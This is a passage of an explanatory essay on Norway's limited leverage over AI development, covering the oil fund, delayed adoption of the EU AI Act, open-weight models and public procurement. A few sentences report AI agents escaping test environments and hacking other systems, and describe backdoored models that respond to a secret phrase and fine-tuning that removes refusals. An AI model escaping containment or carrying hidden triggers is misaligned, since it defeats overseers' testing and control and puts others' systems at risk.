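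A data centre like that puts compute in Norway but doesn't give Norway control of it, because whoever rents the machines decides what to train and run on them. The state could ask for something in return for a grid connection, such as computing time for Norwegian researchers or early access for Norwegian testers. It couldn't ask for too much, because Sweden and Finland also have cheap power and want the investment. Norwegian households and factories need the electricity too.

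According to Trong-Johansen's interview in July, Strümke wants Norway to have nuclear power, but she does not seem to have suggested publicly that Norway should use its electricity to bargain with AI companies.

### The oil fund

Norway's largest asset in this field is its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil and gas income abroad. On average, the fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. In mid-2025 it owned 1.35 percent of Microsoft, a stake worth about 50 billion dollars. Few countries have a comparable fund, and its existence is the most obvious objection to the claim that Norway has no means of influence over AI development.

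But 1.35 percent of the shares gives the fund only a small part of the vote. In December 2025 the fund voted for a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in some of the countries where it operates, and against keeping Satya Nadella as chair of the board. Microsoft's management won both votes. At Meta the fund has even less chance of winning a vote, because Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares that give him a majority of the votes. The fund's rules also cap its holding at 10 percent of the votes in a listed company, so Norway could not buy control. Parliament could change the rules, but the fund is meant to be a financial investor, and other countries might not welcome a state that bought companies to steer them.

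The fund could also threaten to sell its shares, but they have earned Norway a great deal of money, and other investors would probably buy them. Parliament weakened this threat in November 2025 by suspending the fund's ethical exclusions while it had the rules reviewed. The aim was to protect Norway's returns, as the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had feared that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies.

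These shares also make Norway financially dependent on big technology companies, because the government pays for part of its budget from the fund. Nicolai Tangen, who heads the fund, has warned lawmakers that its concentration in these companies is unprecedented, and the finance minister spoke of a "great risk", according to IPE's *NBIM’s Tangen warns lawmakers of SWF’s unprecedented big tech concentration*. If regulation or competition cut the companies' profits, Norwegians might gain as users and citizens but would lose as owners.

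## Could public rules and open models put AI under democratic control?

Strümke has supported public regulation and independent research, and she has signed a letter asking the government to reduce the technology companies' power over Norway. She has never set out a full programme for bringing AI under democratic control, and she has said very little in public about open-weight models, which others often propose as the answer.

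### From a charging cable to an open letter

In 2024, when the EU was introducing its AI Act, Strümke told Norwegian SciTech News that she was "not a fan of regulation for regulation's sake". She still wanted Norway to take part, because cooperation with the EU matters politically and because she thinks AI should not exploit people's weaknesses. She compared doing without such rules to ignoring traffic rules, with everyone free to drive as fast as they wanted until something went horribly wrong.

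Strümke accepted that nothing could stop China or the United States from having laxer rules, but she expected others to follow the EU, as they had before. She cited the USB-C charging cable, which the EU made standard despite protests from technology companies, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which much of the world has imitated.

The cable is the better example because a manufacturer saves money by making one version of a phone for everyone. An AI company can more easily offer Europeans a different service, or none. The GDPR did spread, but it didn't end the click-through consent that Strümke criticised in the same interview. She hoped the newer EU rules would make such data collection harder.

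On 27 February 2026, she was one of more than 30 individuals who joined 23 organisations in writing to the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and two other ministers. The letter, Forbrukerrådet's *Norge må frigjøre seg fra teknologigigantenes kontroll* (2026), came from the Norwegian Consumer Council, and the title means "Norway must free itself from the tech giants' control". The signatories made three demands:

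- Consumers should have stronger rights to control, repair and change their products, and to switch to other services.
- Public bodies should have to consider open source code and open protocols when they buy software or review earlier purchases.
- Supervisory authorities should have enough resources to enforce existing rules, especially against the largest companies.

The letter doesn't mention AI. It is good evidence that Strümke wants Norway to depend less on big technology companies, but it doesn't show what she would do about frontier models.

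The signatories refer to *Breaking Free*, a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council about "enshittification". The writer Cory Doctorow uses this word for a process in which a company attracts users with a good service, exploits them to win business customers, and finally exploits those customers too. One chapter presents generative AI as the next area for this decline. Strümke is not among the report's named authors or contributors, and her signature on the letter doesn't show that she agrees with everything in the report. LO, the largest Norwegian trade union confederation, and an adviser at the liberal think tank Civita also signed, probably for different reasons.

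According to Akademikerne, Strümke added in her October speech that she had a feeling there was not much room for mistakes or for waiting to see what happens. That would make it hard to rely on EU rules, which reach Norway slowly.

### The slow road from Brussels to Oslo

An EU regulation applies directly in the member states, but not in Norway. A committee of the EU and the three other EEA countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, first has to add it to the EEA Agreement, sometimes with adaptations. Adding the AI Act also requires a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement, so Norway is not bound until its parliament has consented, according to a 2024 ministry note on Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law. Norwegian experts can advise the Commission while it drafts a rule, but Norway has no vote when the EU adopts it. Norway can then refuse to add the rule to the agreement,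 at the risk of losing part of the agreement.

The government published a draft AI law in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026. By August 2026 the law was behind schedule. Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, hoped to put a bill before parliament in the spring of 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

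Meanwhile, the EU changed the act that Norway was preparing to copy. Under a deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the duties for high-risk AI will apply only from December 2027 in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products. According to Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, the amendments took effect in the EU on 27 July, and Norway opened a consultation on them on 30 October.

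The delay already makes a legal difference. Since 2 August, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and to label deepfakes. These duties don't apply in Norway, although Norwegian companies must follow them for systems meant for use in the EU. Tung pointed out that Norwegian data protection, copyright and criminal law still cover AI. Many global companies will probably label their chatbots for Norwegians too, because a single version is simpler, as in Strümke's example of the charging cable. But if a company doesn't, Norway's future AI supervisor, the communications authority Nkom, has no AI law to enforce.

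For her worry about personalised feeds, the AI Act may matter less than the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess the risks their services create for society. In September 2025, the Ministry of Culture and Equality's *Big Tech and democracy* still listed the Digital Services Act among the laws the government was considering adopting through the EEA.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

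Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model and have independent experts test it if the company's written answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It can also require the company not to log what the testers do. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

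The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or blocked a model so far. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about whether the rules will work.

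A more serious problem is that some lawyers think the act exempts this kind of testing as research. The EU's threat to keep a model off the market also means little to a company that isn't selling it. The models behind OpenAI's October manuscripts were for internal use, so the EU may have the least power over the models Strümke used as her example.

In *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse*, the Norwegian commentator Hauglid (2026) compares relying on the AI Act for protection against an AI apocalypse to expecting the rules for New Year's fireworks to prevent nuclear accidents. The comparison fits most of the act, which deals with particular uses such as recruitment, but it fits less well with the part on general-purpose models, which lets the Commission investigate large-scale risks. Even so, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a mild approach in September,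 inviting the leading laboratories to discuss how to support the industry's own efforts to regulate the pace of development, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU varsler KI-strategi i november*.

The Commission's right to appoint independent experts fits best with Strümke's call for independent research. These experts could examine a model that its owner would rather keep closed, but would first have to declare any interests. They must also keep trade secrets, so the public might learn their conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Strümke has long argued for using researchers in this way. In the title of a 2022 newspaper piece, she and Ishita Barua said that research groups were ready to help keep algorithms under control.

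### Protection without a vote

Strümke's hope in 2024 for EU rules is compatible with her later remark that Norway influences no part of AI's global development. The EU, with some 450 million people, may be able to change what American companies do, and Norwegians may benefit even if Norway has no influence. The ministry's note on Europalov supports her remark. The ministry expects the new enforcement rules to have little effect on Norwegian businesses, because few or none of them provide general-purpose models.

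EU rules are harder to reconcile with Strümke's wish for Norway to steer itself. Adopting rules that other countries have voted on gives Norway protection, but she said in October that protection was not enough. EU membership would give Norway a vote, but Norwegians rejected it in referendums in 1972 and 1994.

### What a downloaded model gives a small country

Strümke does not seem to have said publicly whether companies should publish their models' weights. None of the titles on her NTNU publication list, which runs to the spring of 2025, is about open-weight models, and the February letter mentions open source code, which is not the same as open weights. Her research does benefit from openness, as in a 2024 paper with Patrik Hammersborg on explaining "large open-source chess models". But she could find open chess models useful and still think that some other models are too dangerous to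 publish.

Other people make the case for open models. Linåker, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, argues that states will need open source AI to keep control of their public services and avoid domination by a third party. Most "open" models are not fully open source, and Voormann, in *Make AI models open source, but do it right!*, asks companies to publish their training data and code as well.

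Still, weights alone are very useful to a small country. Once Norway has downloaded them, it keeps the model even if a foreign government imposes an export control like the one in June. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records abroad, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Researchers can measure which parts of the network respond to a given input, or switch parts off and see what changes.

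A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase may never find it, even with all the model's weights. In 2022, Strümke wrote a newspaper piece titled "Intelligent machines can have secret backdoors". Without the training data, nobody outside the company can properly check what the model learned from.

Norway also needs compute. Holding one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes about ten AI chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. The national supercomputer, Olivia, might hold 30 copies if researchers stopped using it for everything else. That could probably keep some essential services going in an emergency, but it would not be enough to give every Norwegian office worker an AI assistant.

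Open weights also don't give Norway a say in the next model. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) notes that many people celebrate open source as a way to democratise AI, and studies the commercial interests behind it. A company may publish weights to attract developers or undercut a rival, and can stop when doing so no longer benefits the company.

### Three months behind, and Chinese

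The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. Raschka calculates that in December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month delay hardly matters for most work in a Norwegian municipality. The comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap to the strongest models in existence is larger.

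Norway could therefore reduce its dependence on American companies quite cheaply by using Chinese models. It would then depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing models, and on models trained under Chinese law and censorship. This different kind of dependence is milder in one way, since nobody in China can switch off a model file stored in Norway. But a ministry might reasonably hesitate to use a model with possible backdoors for sensitive work, and it could choose the American one instead if it accepted another three months' delay.

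### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. When Anthropic learned of the jailbreak in June, it could train a new filter and apply it to every user's requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that. Anyone with the weights and some compute can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A state that wants to ban the model has to find every copy.

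Supporters of open models reply that only the harm a release adds should count. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, keeping one model closed protects nobody, while openness lets far more people find and repair its faults. Anthropic's own tests in June gave this argument some support, because the weaker Kimi K2.7 found the same security holes as Fable 5. Open-weight models were also six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which gives companies with access to the best closed models time to look for holes before attackers have an equally capable open one.

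The reply is convincing for models that add little to what people can already do. It gets weaker as models improve, because half a year is too short to repair old hospital equipment or a power grid, and some harms, such as help with biological weapons, can't be repaired quickly. A sensible compromise is to test each model before release and keep the weights private if the model adds a serious danger. That decision is mostly not Norway's to make, though, and a Norwegian agency that runs a model already available worldwide adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse.

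Open weights also make democratic control harder in one respect. They reduce the company's power over a model without giving that power to a parliament. The Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market, but the order does little about copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who wants both strict public rules and open frontier models has to say which should take priority when they conflict, and Strümke has not had to do so publicly.

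### Buying differently

Norway can change what its public sector buys without waiting for Brussels or a Chinese company. In June 2026, the Consumer Council and two unions, Tekna and Nito, advised Tung on how to do this, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren roper varsku om tek-gigantenes overtak*. They wanted clearer guidance for buying, outsourcing and developing digital services. They also wanted open source code to be the standard in relevant purchases, and organisations to be able to move their data to a new system.

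The advice goes further than the letter Strümke signed in February, which only asked public bodies to consider open source. Tung was receptive. She said there was good reason to warn about dependence on single companies, and that requiring open code and formats would let in new suppliers and strengthen competition.

Norwegian public bodies are too small to make Microsoft change its products, and according to the February letter they have little or no bargaining power with the tech giants. But they can be very important customers for a small software company. The letter cites France as an example of what such a policy can achieve, and values the reuse of open source code there at 20 million dollars. If that figure is right, it is a modest return on a policy that began in 2012.

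Open source code also gives users less control over AI than over ordinary software. A municipality could buy a case-handling system whose code is completely open but which sends every document to a closed American model. To be able to leave the supplier, the municipality would also have to write the kind of emergency exits that Olsen recommends into the contract. Even then, it may have to give up a model that the supplier has adapted to its work, because it doesn't own the weights.

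Torgeir Micaelsen, who has replaced Tung as minister, has to balance dependence on foreign technology companies against the wish for more national freedom to act, as Haraldsen (2026) wrote in September in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*. The government is now replacing its 2020 AI strategy, and Micaelsen could use the new one to turn the June advice into requirements for public buyers.
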